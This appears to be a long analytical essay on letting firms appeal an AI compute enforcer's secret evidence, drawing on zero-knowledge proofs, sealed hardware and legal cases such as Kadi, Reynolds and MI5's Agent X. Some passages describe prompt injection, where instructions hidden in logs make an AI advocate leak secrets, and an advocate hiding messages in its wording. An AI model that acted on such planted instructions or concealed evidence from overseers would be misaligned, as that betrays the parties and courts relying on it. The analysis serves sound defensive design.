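For computer files, some proofs rely on commitments, which seal numbers but still allow arithmetic on them. In one scheme, the seal on a number *m* is *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public numbers and *r* is a random key. (The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime.) Multiplying the seals on *m*₁ and *m*₂ adds the exponents, which gives a seal on *m*₁ + *m*₂. An enforcer that sealed its number of false alarms each month could publish the total for the year and the sum of the twelve keys. Anyone could then multiply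 the twelve seals and check the total without learning any month's figure.

Other commitments work for any program, because every program can be reduced to many repetitions of one simple operation on ones and zeros. The enforcer seals each digit of its secret file. The firm's computer then runs a public checking program on the sealed digits, without seeing what they are, and produces one sealed digit as the result. The enforcer sends the firm the key to that digit alone. If the digit is a 1, the secret file passed the check.

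### A proof for the data-centre case

With these tools, the firm's appeal could run as follows.

1. Before any accusation, independent experts test the detector, and the enforcer publishes a commitment to the version they approved, including its decision limit.
2. Every sensor signs its readings with a secret key and adds the time and place. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered a reading. Each day the enforcer also publishes a commitment to all the readings it has received, so that it can't drop inconvenient ones later.
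3. The detector flags the firm's harbour site.
4. When the firm appeals, the enforcer proves in zero knowledge that the committed program gives the result "training" when it runs on every signed reading from the harbour site between 3 March and 7 April.
5. The firm checks the proof on its own computer.

The firm doesn't learn what the readings were, or even whether they measured power or heat. The enforcer has to seal the list of sensors too, since a known power meter's public key would reveal the method.

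*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of proving that a decision followed a sealed policy, so that people could check that an agency had applied a fixed rule instead of deciding on a whim. Such proofs can also show that an agency used the same policy for everyone, according to the talk *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*.

Bamberger and colleagues sketch a version for secret DNA software, in which a regulator signs the approved program and prosecutors prove that their result came from a program with that signature. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a working prototype based on real cases in which police had collected evidence with a modified file-sharing program. A defence expert could use it to check police claims about the software while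 the software stayed hidden.

A zero-knowledge proof that a program ran correctly takes far more computing than running the program, but such proofs are becoming practical for AI. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. A program that looks for dips in a power reading could be much smaller than that model.

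The enforcer has to prepare all this before the dispute, and a reviewing body could give it a reason to. *Law Enforcement Privilege* recommends that American courts limit police secrecy claims according to the safeguards the police had in place before the dispute. Similarly, the reviewing body could refuse to protect the secrecy of any detector that the enforcer hadn't sealed before flagging the firm.

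### What the proof leaves open

The proof would stop the enforcer from altering the readings, inventing a flag, or writing a new detector to catch a firm it disliked. The enforcer could also use such proofs to show that the laboratory had tested the sealed program, not a version that had since been corrected.

A valid proof doesn't show that the detector is accurate. A detector that wrongly flags 40% of climate simulations would still produce a valid proof every time. The enforcer could add a proof of how the sealed program scored on the laboratory's test runs, but the value of that score would depend on which runs the laboratory chose.

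The proof also does not show that the sensors were right. A signature shows which sensor produced a reading, but that sensor may be badly calibrated or connected to a cable that also supplies the tenant next door. Bamberger and colleagues warn that a proof run on false data is meaningless, whether the data is false by accident or through fraud.

The meaning of the rule is also a separate question. Suppose the firm did two training runs of 6×10²³ FLOP each, the second continuing from the first. A program can add them and report a violation, but someone still has to decide whether the rule treats them as one run. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs even when the rules themselves are secret. This might restrain officials, but it wouldn't help a firm that couldn't know what the rules were.

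The firm's main complaint would also remain, because after checking the proof it still wouldn't know to look in its logs for the pauses.

A zero-knowledge proof also establishes only the claim that someone chose to test. It would not have exposed the omission in FST's code, for instance, unless someone had already suspected it. Bamberger and colleagues accept that limited disclosure can prevent such discoveries. They also worry that proofs that are easy to produce will encourage secrecy where ordinary disclosure would have been acceptable.

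According to a talk announced by Aarhus University, these tools let legal processes honour everyone's rights instead of balancing harms. That is plausible if the dispute is about whether the enforcer ran the approved program, but a firm that disputes what the readings mean still can't answer the case against it.

### Sealing every case

Commitments may be more useful for checking the enforcer's whole record than for deciding one appeal. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for American surveillance orders, which courts often keep secret so that the target doesn't find out. Judges, police and companies publish a commitment to each action they take and then prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent with one another. They also produce joint statistics by *multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate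 a total without showing each other their own figures. Frankle and colleagues found that the system could handle the whole federal judiciary's workload.

An AI enforcer could publish a cryptographic commitment each time its detector flagged a site, and another when it learned the outcome. The reviewing body could count these commitments, so the enforcer could no longer hide its false alarms through parallel construction, in which it presents a case as if it had begun with other evidence. The enforcer could still misreport an outcome, so inspectors would need to sign their findings.

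### Evidence from outside the computer

The protocol depends on the sensors' signatures because a zero-knowledge proof has difficulty with facts from outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) showed that some calculations that consult an outside source, such as a doctor or a laboratory test, cannot have such a proof.

The argument uses an enormous table of random ones and zeros. A small version would have 20 columns and 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. Someone claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and wants to prove it without saying which row. Anyone who knows the row's label can check the claim with 20 lookups. Without the label, a checker might have to search most of the table, and about 37% of such tables have no all-zero row.

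A cheat with one of those tables could pick a row at random, pretend it is all zeros, and send exactly the messages an honest person would send about a real all-zero row. The checker has to reject these messages, but she would have to accept the same messages if the row really were all zeros. The two cases differ only in the contents of that row, so she can't tell them apart without looking at it, and to do that she needs its label, which is the secret. So any checker who can't be fooled learns the secret, however much time she has.

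Chiesa and colleagues compare the table to drug discovery. Each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means the molecule passed. A buyer who wants to repeat the tests has to submit the molecule's structure, which the seller wants to hide.

This result means that no general method can give a zero-knowledge proof for every claim about the physical world. Some claims may still have one, and real measurements are not random tables. But the firm is in a similar position to the buyer. To check the enforcer's evidence directly, it would have to ask whether its power consumption dipped every 20 minutes, and knowing to ask that would reveal the method. Even then, it couldn't measure in October what its chips did in March.

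Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, which requires the outside source to sign each answer together with the question. The person making the claim keeps the record of questions, answers and signatures, because it would reveal the secret. He proves in zero knowledge that he has a record with valid signatures that supports his claim, and the checker does not have to consult the source again. The proof is an ordinary calculation on digital files, and the method works for every source that can sign. Its security depends only on hash functions of the kind used for commitments.

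The checker then has to trust the source instead. The source sees every question and must sign only true answers and keep its key private. If the enforcer owned the sensors and held their keys, it could sign invented readings and produce a valid proof from them. An independent body should make and inspect the sensors. An electricity company might also sign its own meter readings, since it has less reason than the enforcer to want the firm convicted.

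Some evidence doesn't fit this scheme well. A former employee's signature on her report proves only that she wrote it. An intercepted file may be unsigned, or signed by someone who wanted to incriminate the firm.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to do without a trusted signer when the object is still available and both sides can attend the measurement. In its example, a country wants to prove that a warhead it is about to dismantle is genuine without revealing the design. The inspector already accepts a second warhead, the template, as genuine and wants to know whether the two are identical.

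The country fires neutrons through each warhead at a set of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. If 300 neutrons should reach one detector, the country secretly starts that detector's count at 700 so that it ends at 1,000. It chooses every other detector's starting count so that it also ends at 1,000. If the warhead matches the template, the inspector sees about 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If the warhead is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector shows 1,100.

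The country could try to cheat by starting the fake's detector at 600. But it has to prepare two sets of detectors, one for each warhead, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes with which warhead. If the sets differ, she has an even chance of putting the wrong one behind the fake, so after five rounds the country would have only a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected. A team at Princeton later tested the technique on metal objects and showed that it could compare them without revealing their shape or composition.

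The method can't show that the template is a real warhead, so the inspector has to establish that another way, for instance by choosing one at random from a missile on active duty. It would also be little use in the data-centre case, because the run ended months ago and there is nothing left to put in front of the detectors.

### Review inside sealed hardware

Another approach is to let a machine read everything but restrict what it outputs. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area where a program can work on data that the computer's owner can't read. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program running there, which outsiders can check. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with versions of this feature.

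The reviewing body could put the closed material and the firm's logs into such a machine, run an agreed program on both, and release only the result. This would take less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation. It would also allow a much more open-ended search, because the program could be a language model.

But the secret is then only as safe as the hardware. The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) warns that whoever operates a protected computer may still work out the data through side channels, which are indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost less than $1,000. The attackers needed physical access to the computer, so the reviewing body should keep it where neither the firm nor the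 enforcer can reach it.

The UN handbook says that no known technique solves the whole privacy problem and recommends combining several. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues describe how to combine them in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). *Structured transparency* means deciding in advance who may learn what, and for which purpose, and then building a system that allows only that. It has five parts, which in the data-centre case might look like this:

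| Part | Use in the firm's appeal |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The firm can't see the detector, and the enforcer can't see the firm's logs |
| Output privacy | Nobody can reconstruct the detector from the result |
| Input verification | Signatures show where the readings came from |
| Output verification | A proof or a signed statement from the processor shows which program ran |
| Flow governance | No single party can change the rules about what the machine releases |

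Input verification is the weak point here as well, because the firm could forge its logs before it hands them over.

### An AI advocate that the court can erase

After a human advocate reads the closed material, the judge must restrict the advocate's contact with the appellant, because nobody can make the advocate forget the material. An AI advocate could, in principle, question the firm, read the secrets and send the judge its conclusions. The reviewing body would then erase the AI.

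The reviewing body could also run two copies. The first would receive no secret material, so it could question the firm's engineers for as long as the engineers liked and collect all five weeks of logs. The second, inside the sealed hardware, would receive the interviews, the logs and the closed material, but would have no contact with the firm. It could search millions of log lines and find that the recorded pauses match the dips in the power readings, which a human advocate might miss.

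The second copy could give the judge its full reasoning in the closed hearing. The firm would receive only one of a few fixed answers, such as "the logs support the firm's explanation" or "the logs do not help". With four possible answers, the firm would learn at most two bits. A free-form letter would be much riskier, because an advocate can hide a message in its choice of words.

Most of the parts needed for an AI system that searches secret evidence for defences without revealing the secrets already exist. Language models can search logs and compare them with other data, and some AI chips have protected memory. In 2024 Rahaman and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI agents read information before deciding whether to buy it, then forgot whatever they didn't buy. But a court would need evidence that the complete system could find good defences and keep secrets from an opponent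 trying to extract them, and a simulated market can't provide that.

Chiesa and colleagues mention research in which a specially written email or web page tricked an AI assistant into leaking sensitive information. A guilty firm could similarly hide instructions in its logs, telling the advocate to give one answer if the enforcer had measured power and another if it had measured heat. Restricting the advocate to fixed answers limits how much such a trick can reveal but doesn't prevent it.

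Sealed hardware would still be needed if two AI systems argued opposite sides before a judge, an arrangement that AI oversight researchers have proposed and call *debate*. Chiesa and colleagues show that if both sides know the secret, either could pass it to the judge. If only one side knows it, their table argument still applies, because the opponent and the judge could share what they learn and act as a single checker.

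Erasing the advocate is fairly easy, because a language model usually holds what it reads in temporary memory, which the reviewing body can delete without changing the model. Proving that nobody made a copy first is much harder, so the guarantee again depends on the hardware. Erasure also destroys the record a higher court would need if the advocate had made a mistake. The reviewing body could keep an encrypted record and split the key among several judges, but then the secret would still exist.

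Starting a fresh copy for each case would avoid the "taint" problem of human advocates. But a fresh copy couldn't compare cases, so the reviewing body would still need a permanent team, human or AI, to look for contradictions in the closed files.

### What the advocate's questions reveal

Sometimes the logs won't contain the answer, because the firm may have deleted its record of the pauses. The second copy might then question the firm, but asking whether anything in the building stops every 20 minutes would reveal the detection method, just as it would if a human advocate asked.

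Hiding the question among random decoys works badly if the enforcer uses the same detector in many cases. Suppose the advocate sends 50 questions, of which 49 are decoys picked at random from a list of 1,000. After one appeal, a violator has 50 candidates for the real question. If a second appeal involves the same detector, only two or three of the original decoys are likely to appear again. After a third, the real question will probably be the only one that has appeared every time. A standard questionnaire would avoid this, but only for questions that someone had thought of in advance.

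The reviewing body could instead use the fact that it can copy an AI advocate. It could ask 100 copies that have seen nothing secret what they would like to know from the firm. If 30 of them want to ask about regular pauses, the question is fairly ordinary. An advocate that had seen the dips might be certain to ask it, which is about 3.3 times as likely as for an uninformed copy, so the question would reveal roughly 1.7 bits. If only one copy in 100 thought of it, the question would reveal 6.6 bits. (This assumes that an advocate with different secret evidence would ask about pauses as often as an uninformed one.)

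A judge could then allow any question that at least a quarter of the uninformed copies had asked, which would limit the leak to two bits. She would have to add each leak to a running total across all appeals. She would also tend to block the most unusual questions, which an advocate is least likely to think of without the secret evidence. An innocent firm whose defence depended on such a question would still have to hope its logs contained the answer.

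## International bodies that act on intelligence they may not share

A domestic court can make a government choose between disclosing its evidence and losing the case. International bodies often can't force that choice, because the evidence belongs to one of their member states.

Suppose one country's spy satellite helped the enforcer find the harbour site, which is in a rival country. Intelligence services usually share information on condition that nobody passes it on without their consent, a rule called *originator control*. If the enforcer broke this rule to give the firm a fair hearing, the satellite's owner might never help it again. Special advocates would also be hard to find, because each state vets lawyers for access to its own secrets and there is no security clearance that every state accepts.

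A state can also exploit a leak better than most people who appeal to SIAC. A rival government that read a gist with exact dates could compare the dates with known satellite orbits and work out which satellite to hide from.

### The "alleged studies"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. It has no spies, so it depends on member states to tell it what other states are hiding. In the mid-2000s it received documents that seemed to describe secret Iranian work on a nuclear weapon. The agency called this work the "alleged studies", which included making a uranium compound known as green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning the payload chamber of a missile. Common Dreams (2009), which was sceptical of the documents, reported that the United States had brought them to the agency and that they had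 caused a serious conflict among the agency's staff.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes Iran's response, which included a 117-page presentation. Iran confirmed that some of the information was true but said that the documents were forgeries, pointing to flaws in their form and format. The agency had shown Iran electronic versions of the documents, but Iran said it needed copies to prove they were forged.

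ElBaradei told the IAEA's board in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. In another statement, he asked the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them.

Iran probably knew enough to meet the standard of *AF (No 3)*. It knew which projects the agency was asking about, and the documents named people and workshops. But it disputed whether the evidence was genuine, and a summary of what a document says doesn't help much in checking that. The agency knew from experience how useful copies are. In 2003 it had examined letters about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger and quickly found they were fakes, partly because one had the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier.

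Iran's position also had a weakness. The agency asked it to say which parts of the documents were true and which false, and Iran could have done this without copies. The agency also asked to interview people named in the documents, visit three workshops, and see original letters that Iran admitted existed. By September 2008 Iran had agreed to none of this. It worried that answering would expose secrets about its conventional missiles, so each side was waiting for the other to disclose something first.

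Under the rule in *Jencks*, prosecutors who refused to hand over their informants' reports had to drop the case. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, kept its questions to Iran open. It had not detected any use of nuclear material in the alleged studies, but it told Iran that it couldn't rule out undeclared nuclear work until Iran resolved those questions. This approach is easier to defend for an inspectorate, whose job is to reassure other states, than for an enforcer that imposes penalties. But the distinction was less clear in Iran's case, because the UN Security Council had already imposed sanctions and was demanding that Iran answer the agency.

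In November 2011 the agency published a detailed account of the allegations and said that more than ten states had supplied information. In July 2015, when Iran reached a nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed to a timetable for settling the agency's questions. That December the agency concluded in its final assessment that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had done some further work later. It found that the work had not gone beyond studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it found no credible signs of such work after 2009. The agency's board closed the matter two weeks later.

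No court ruled on whether the documents were genuine, and the governments on the board had a strong reason to close the matter because the deal depended on it. In 2018 Israel displayed a large archive that it said its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The archive supported parts of the allegations, but Iran called it a fabrication too.

An AI enforcer that relied on national intelligence would probably face similar claims of forgery. It could require each state to publish a commitment when handing over a file, but that would not prove the file was genuine.

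### Yassin Kadi and the UN sanctions list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The United States had requested the listing five days after putting him on its own list. Every UN member then had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so through a regulation.

Kadi couldn't sue the Security Council, so he challenged the regulation. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his right to defend himself and his right to have a court review the freeze. Statewatch (2012) notes that the EU's Council, which represents the member governments, had never told him the evidence against him. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but gave the Council three months to explain its reasons before the annulment took effect, according to Agence Europe's *Council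 must explain grounds for inclusions on list* (2008).

The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. The Commission had no other evidence against him, and the Security Council's resolutions did not require the committee to provide any.

Kadi sued again, and in July 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled in his favour for a second time. It said that the EU hadn't violated his rights merely by failing to show him evidence it had never received. But once he disputed the reasons for sanctioning him, the EU had to prove them. Judges can ask for the evidence, and the EU can't refuse because it is secret. If the EU doesn't produce it, the judges must decide the case on what they have.

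If the judges agree that some of the evidence has to stay hidden from the person concerned, they can consider giving him a summary, and they must decide whether the evidence deserves less weight because he couldn't comment on it. This rule is sensible for a detector's output too, since a flag that nobody could challenge is weaker evidence than one that has survived a challenge.

The UN summary gave five reasons for listing Kadi. One was that firms he owned in Albania had funnelled money to extremists. The court found this reason too vague because the summary didn't identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. It considered the other four specific enough, and Kadi had answered each in detail. For example, the summary said a charity he had helped to found was absorbed into al-Qaeda in June 2001, and he produced documents to show that it had stopped operating by 1998. The summary also said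 people might have met at a Bosnian bank in which he was a major shareholder to plan an attack. He replied that no auditor's report on the bank had suggested any link to terrorism.

The Commission replied with arguments but no evidence. A third reason relied on a statement attributed to a militant leader, and the judges could not check whether he had made it. The last concerned a man Kadi had hired in 1992. The court thought this might have justified freezing Kadi's assets in 2002 but was too old to justify keeping them frozen in 2008. The EU lost because it had no proven reason, though one would have been enough.

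The case shows that a gist can be detailed enough for the accused to answer even when nobody can prove the charge. It also took so long that the UN removed Kadi from its list before he won. The removal came in October 2012, almost eleven years after the UN had listed him and nine months before his victory.

A worldwide AI enforcer would probably depend on national governments to carry out its penalties. If it told a government to seize a firm's chips and sent only a summary of its reasons, a court in that country could ask for the evidence, find that the government had none, and order it to return the chips. Firms would then have a reason to build data centres in countries with strict courts. The enforcer could try to prevent this by offering its own review that national courts would trust.

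### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council had already tried something similar. In December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first victory, it created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. Until then, a listed person could apply only through an office called the Focal Point.

The Ombudsperson collects information from governments and then questions the person who made the request, often face to face. A British special advocate would need permission to do this. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Under a similar procedure, someone who had read the enforcer's closed material could ask the firm about its climate model, though the state that supplied the power readings would surely forbid a question about pauses every 20 minutes.

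At first the Ombudsperson's report had little formal force. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi complained in his second lawsuit that a permanent member could then veto the removal. Nobody overturned a recommendation in this way during the five-year term of the first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost. The European Court of Justice still held in 2013 that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

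The UN Ombudsperson can't make a government hand over classified information. The UN has 193 member states, and the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) lists 22 agreements or arrangements for access to such information, plus one made ad hoc. In the two cases that finished during the six months the report covers, seven states didn't answer requests for information. Some of the states that had proposed a listing sent detailed information, while others sent only their opinion. If a state refuses to share its evidence, the Ombudsperson may conclude that the remaining information doesn't justify the listing.

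Most people who complete the process have succeeded, but refusals have become more common. By early 2014 the committee had refused only three requests (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2014). By December 2021 it had granted 65 and refused 23 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021), and by September 2024 it had granted 71 and refused 31. It therefore granted 74% of requests decided by the end of 2021, but only six of the next 14.

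This may be because the early cases included many weak listings from the months after the 2001 attacks, which would leave stronger ones for later. Governments may also have started to share more evidence. Outsiders can't check either explanation, because the UN doesn't publish the names of people whose requests it refuses.

The 2024 report also noted that the office had received no new requests in six months, perhaps because many listed people didn't know it existed. An AI enforcer could easily avoid that problem by explaining the right to appeal in every penalty notice.

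### Using the tip to start an inspection

The enforcer can avoid much of the conflict over disclosure if it uses a secret tip only to decide where to send inspectors, then relies on what they find. The accused can see and dispute the inspectors' photographs and samples without knowing where the tip came from. Unlike parallel construction, this does not require anyone to hide that a tip led to the visit.

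The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives states a strong version of this tool. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The requesting state must explain its concern and provide "all appropriate information", which leaves it some freedom to protect its sources. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

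The convention also lets the accused protect its own secrets through *managed access*. The accused can cover sensitive equipment, remove papers from offices, and ask the inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of searching them all. The inspectors can also limit their chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present, so that they don't learn a company's recipes.

No state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may be enough to deter violations. But governments may also fear that an inspection would find nothing, which would embarrass them and might show the accused state that its hiding place works. An enforcer that didn't care about embarrassment would have one less reason to hesitate.

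An inspection can reveal something about the tip that prompted it, even if nobody describes the tip. If inspectors go straight to an unmarked warehouse, its owner knows that somebody told them about it. The enforcer could hide this by also inspecting other sites at random. If half of its inspections were random, an inspected firm would have no strong reason to suspect an informant, but half the inspections would go to sites the enforcer had no particular reason to suspect.

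In the data-centre case, this approach works well for the hardware violation. Inspectors can count and photograph a cluster of 1,000 chips, so the enforcer would never have to mention the satellite. Proving what the chips had been calculating would be harder.

### When there is nothing left to find

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The United States gave the IAEA its intelligence about the building the following April, and inspectors arrived in June. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium in the soil. Syria said they came from Israeli missiles, but in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

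A training run may leave no traces, unlike uranium, which can sometimes be detected even after a site has been bulldozed. The firm could stop the run within minutes of hearing about an inspection, delete its files and start the climate model. Inspectors arriving the next day would find 1,000 chips running the climate model, just as they would if the firm were innocent.

Managed access could make this worse if the AI enforcer copied the chemical treaty's version, which lets an accused state log off its computers before inspectors enter. Logging off protects secrets that have little to do with the search in a chemical plant, but in a data centre the inspectors need to see the computers. The reviewing body could let a program in sealed hardware read the logs instead, but the logs might already be false.

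The alleged studies created a similar difficulty. Much of what the agency wanted to know concerned designs and computer models of a missile, and soil samples could not show what an engineer's calculation was for. The agency therefore had to rely on documents and interviews, which revived the dispute over copies.

Inspections should work best while the violation is still going on. A five-week run gives the enforcer some time, and chips that kept a tamper-proof record of their work would give it more. But undeclared chips are the least likely to have such a record.

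### What the draft agreement would show the accused

The draft treaty on superintelligence leaves most intelligence work to its members. Under Article X, states may use satellites and other means to watch one another, and a division of the treaty's Coalition Technical Body receives what they choose to share. The division must protect confidential information. The drafters recognise that intelligence services will share their findings only if the risk to their methods is small.

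That is hard to promise because another part of Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. If Japan told the body about a hidden data centre in China, the body would have to pass the report to Beijing. Japan would probably keep its best sources out of the system or share them only with Washington, which runs a separate verification effort. The draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but Article X doesn't explain how it could do so while giving China everything, including a report from a Chinese engineer.

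The draft borrows challenge inspections from the chemical treaty but makes them easier to block. Every member of the draft's Executive Council has to agree to an inspection, and Article X makes no exception for a member whose own territory is under suspicion. The accused state also has to approve the inspectors. If the council agrees, the state must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, which could catch someone carrying a copy of the trained model but wouldn't stop anyone inside from deleting files.

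A state can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. That might be enough if each inspection followed a good human tip, but it would not be enough for an AI enforcer that used inspections to check its detector. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 119 sites, about 100 of them innocent. If 60 of the flagged sites were in one country, inspecting them all would take three years.

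Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of a violation notifies it and the council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days, and the drafters think even five may be too slow for AI. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council provides "appropriate information in its possession" and may hold closed technical sessions. It can then call for sanctions or order the accused state to give up its chips.

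The draft does not define "appropriate", so the accused state might receive the satellite images or only a statement that the council has seen some. Articles X to XII do not guarantee it a gist, a special advocate or an independent judge. The council that decides on the inspection also decides whether there was a violation. The firm is in an even weaker position, because it would know only what its government chose to tell it.

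These articles give the accused the least protection against the most severe consequences. Article XII lets a state sabotage or bomb a site, as a last resort, if it has "credible evidence" that someone there is developing superintelligence. When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement explaining its purpose, its target and when it will stop, but the statement doesn't have to include evidence. The council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good reason, but members must not retaliate against an attack that meets the treaty's conditions.

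The review comes after the attack because showing the evidence first could give the accused time to move the chips. But a later review can't undo a mistaken attack, and the attacker would have a strong incentive to find better evidence after destroying the building. If the treaty required the attacker to publish a commitment to its evidence before striking, the attacker could not present later discoveries as its original grounds. Articles X to XII provide no compensation for a wrongly destroyed site.

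## Whether an AI enforcer can be trusted to disclose what it knows

In a closed hearing, the judge and the special advocate see only what the government gives them. In an open trial the other side would often notice if something was missing, but a closed court has to rely on the government's duty of candour. Under official guidance from 2010, government lawyers should help the court reach the correct result rather than try to win by any means.

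Suppose the AI enforcer's archive contains a test in which its detector mistook the firm's climate model for AI training. If the enforcer doesn't disclose the test, the firm's advocate probably won't ask for it, because she won't know it exists. A cryptographic proof that the enforcer ran the approved detector on genuine readings would still be valid.

### How much of the file a court must see

In a SIAC appeal, the government has to search for material that might help the appellant. That duty doesn't apply when someone challenges a refusal of citizenship or an order keeping a foreigner out of Britain, because in those cases SIAC reviews only whether the decision was lawful and rational.

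Six people brought such challenges. In each case the minister or official relied on a report that someone else had compiled from secret material, and the government wanted to show SIAC little more than the report. SIAC ordered it to disclose all relevant material available to the report's author. The government objected that this could mean searching every source the author might have consulted.

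Brian Leveson, who gave the lead judgment in the High Court's *The Secretary of State for the Home Department v The Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2015), took a middle position. He held that the report alone was not enough, because nobody could test its conclusions without the underlying material, and the special advocates couldn't ask the six for an innocent explanation. But the government had to disclose only the material the report's author had used and, under its duty of candour, anything else that might undermine its evidence or help the other side.

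Under this rule, the firm's advocate would receive the power readings that led the detector to flag the firm. She would receive the failed test only if the enforcer was candid, because the detector didn't use that test in the firm's case.

Leveson made an exception for old decisions. The government could support them with material the author had never relied on, as long as it had existed at the time. He reasoned that if the six won, the government would only decide again using the same material. This is reasonable for a citizenship application, but giving an AI enforcer the same freedom would be dangerous. Suppose the enforcer checks a firm for 1,000 possible signs of illegal training, each of which appears at 1% of innocent firms. On average, it would find about ten at an innocent firm. A judge who saw those ten, and not the 990 checks that found nothing, would think the firm was guilty.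 The reviewing body should therefore hold the enforcer to the evidence it relied on when it flagged the firm. A commitment made before the accusation would establish what that evidence was.

### The Reynolds accident report

American courts have sometimes taken the government's word about a secret document without reading it. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report, but the Air Force replied that releasing it would seriously hamper national security.

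The trial judge offered to read the report in private. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned his decision. It held that a judge should not insist on seeing a document, even alone, if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger that disclosing it would expose military secrets. The ruling became the basis of the modern American state secrets privilege. The widows settled for about three quarters of what the trial judge had awarded them.

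The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found a copy through the internet. The report gave no details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the plane lacked heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to reduce the risk of engine fires.

The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It thought the Air Force might have been worried about technical details of the B-29 itself, not only the equipment on board. That is possible, since the Air Force was still flying B-29s when it made the claim. But no judge tested the claim at the time, and half a century later it was too late to question the officials who made it.

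A closed hearing protects well against this kind of failure because the judge reads the document, but it protects much less when the document is false.

### MI5's false evidence about Agent X

In January 2022 the attorney general asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying a man known as X. The BBC wanted to report that he was a violent neo-Nazi who had abused two partners while working as an informant for MI5. A senior MI5 officer, Witness A, stated in writing that MI5 had never told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone whether X was an informant. In fact MI5's head of communications, later known as Officer 2, had told De Simone in phone calls in June 2020 that X was an informant.

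The falsehood affected how much of the case took place in secret, but not whether the BBC could name X, whose identity the injunction still protects. The High Court judges explained in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025) that whether MI5 had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying was central to the decision to allow a closed procedure.

Several people had a chance to expose the error. De Simone told the court that he remembered the calls differently. The special advocates asked for notes of the calls, and MI5 repeated its account with more detail. Then inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees MI5's use of informants, read X's file and concluded that MI5 had told a journalist about him. They put this in a draft report in February 2023 and called the decision "extraordinary". MI5 disputed the draft, and IPCO removed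 the finding.

By then one of the women, known as Beth, was suing MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. The tribunal's own lawyer read about the dispute over the draft in closed papers, but felt she couldn't challenge IPCO's final conclusion. Beth's lawyers might have pursued the dispute, but they weren't allowed to see those papers. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled against Beth on the secrecy question and found that MI5 had gone to "extensive lengths" to uphold its policy. The tribunal set out this history a year later in *Beth v Security Service* (2025).

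The courts learned the truth only because De Simone had kept notes and recordings of the calls, which he produced in late 2024. An appellant would rarely have such proof. The firm in the data-centre case has its own logs but no record of what happened inside the enforcer.

Witness A's statement to the tribunal didn't mention that he had no direct knowledge of the calls or that he had seen no written records from the time. The High Court has since told agencies to let the person with the most direct knowledge give evidence. If an officer speaks for the whole agency, he must name the people his information came from and explain what independent checks he made. An AI enforcer could follow a similar rule by listing the source of every fact in its closed case and every source it had failed to check.

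### The investigations that followed

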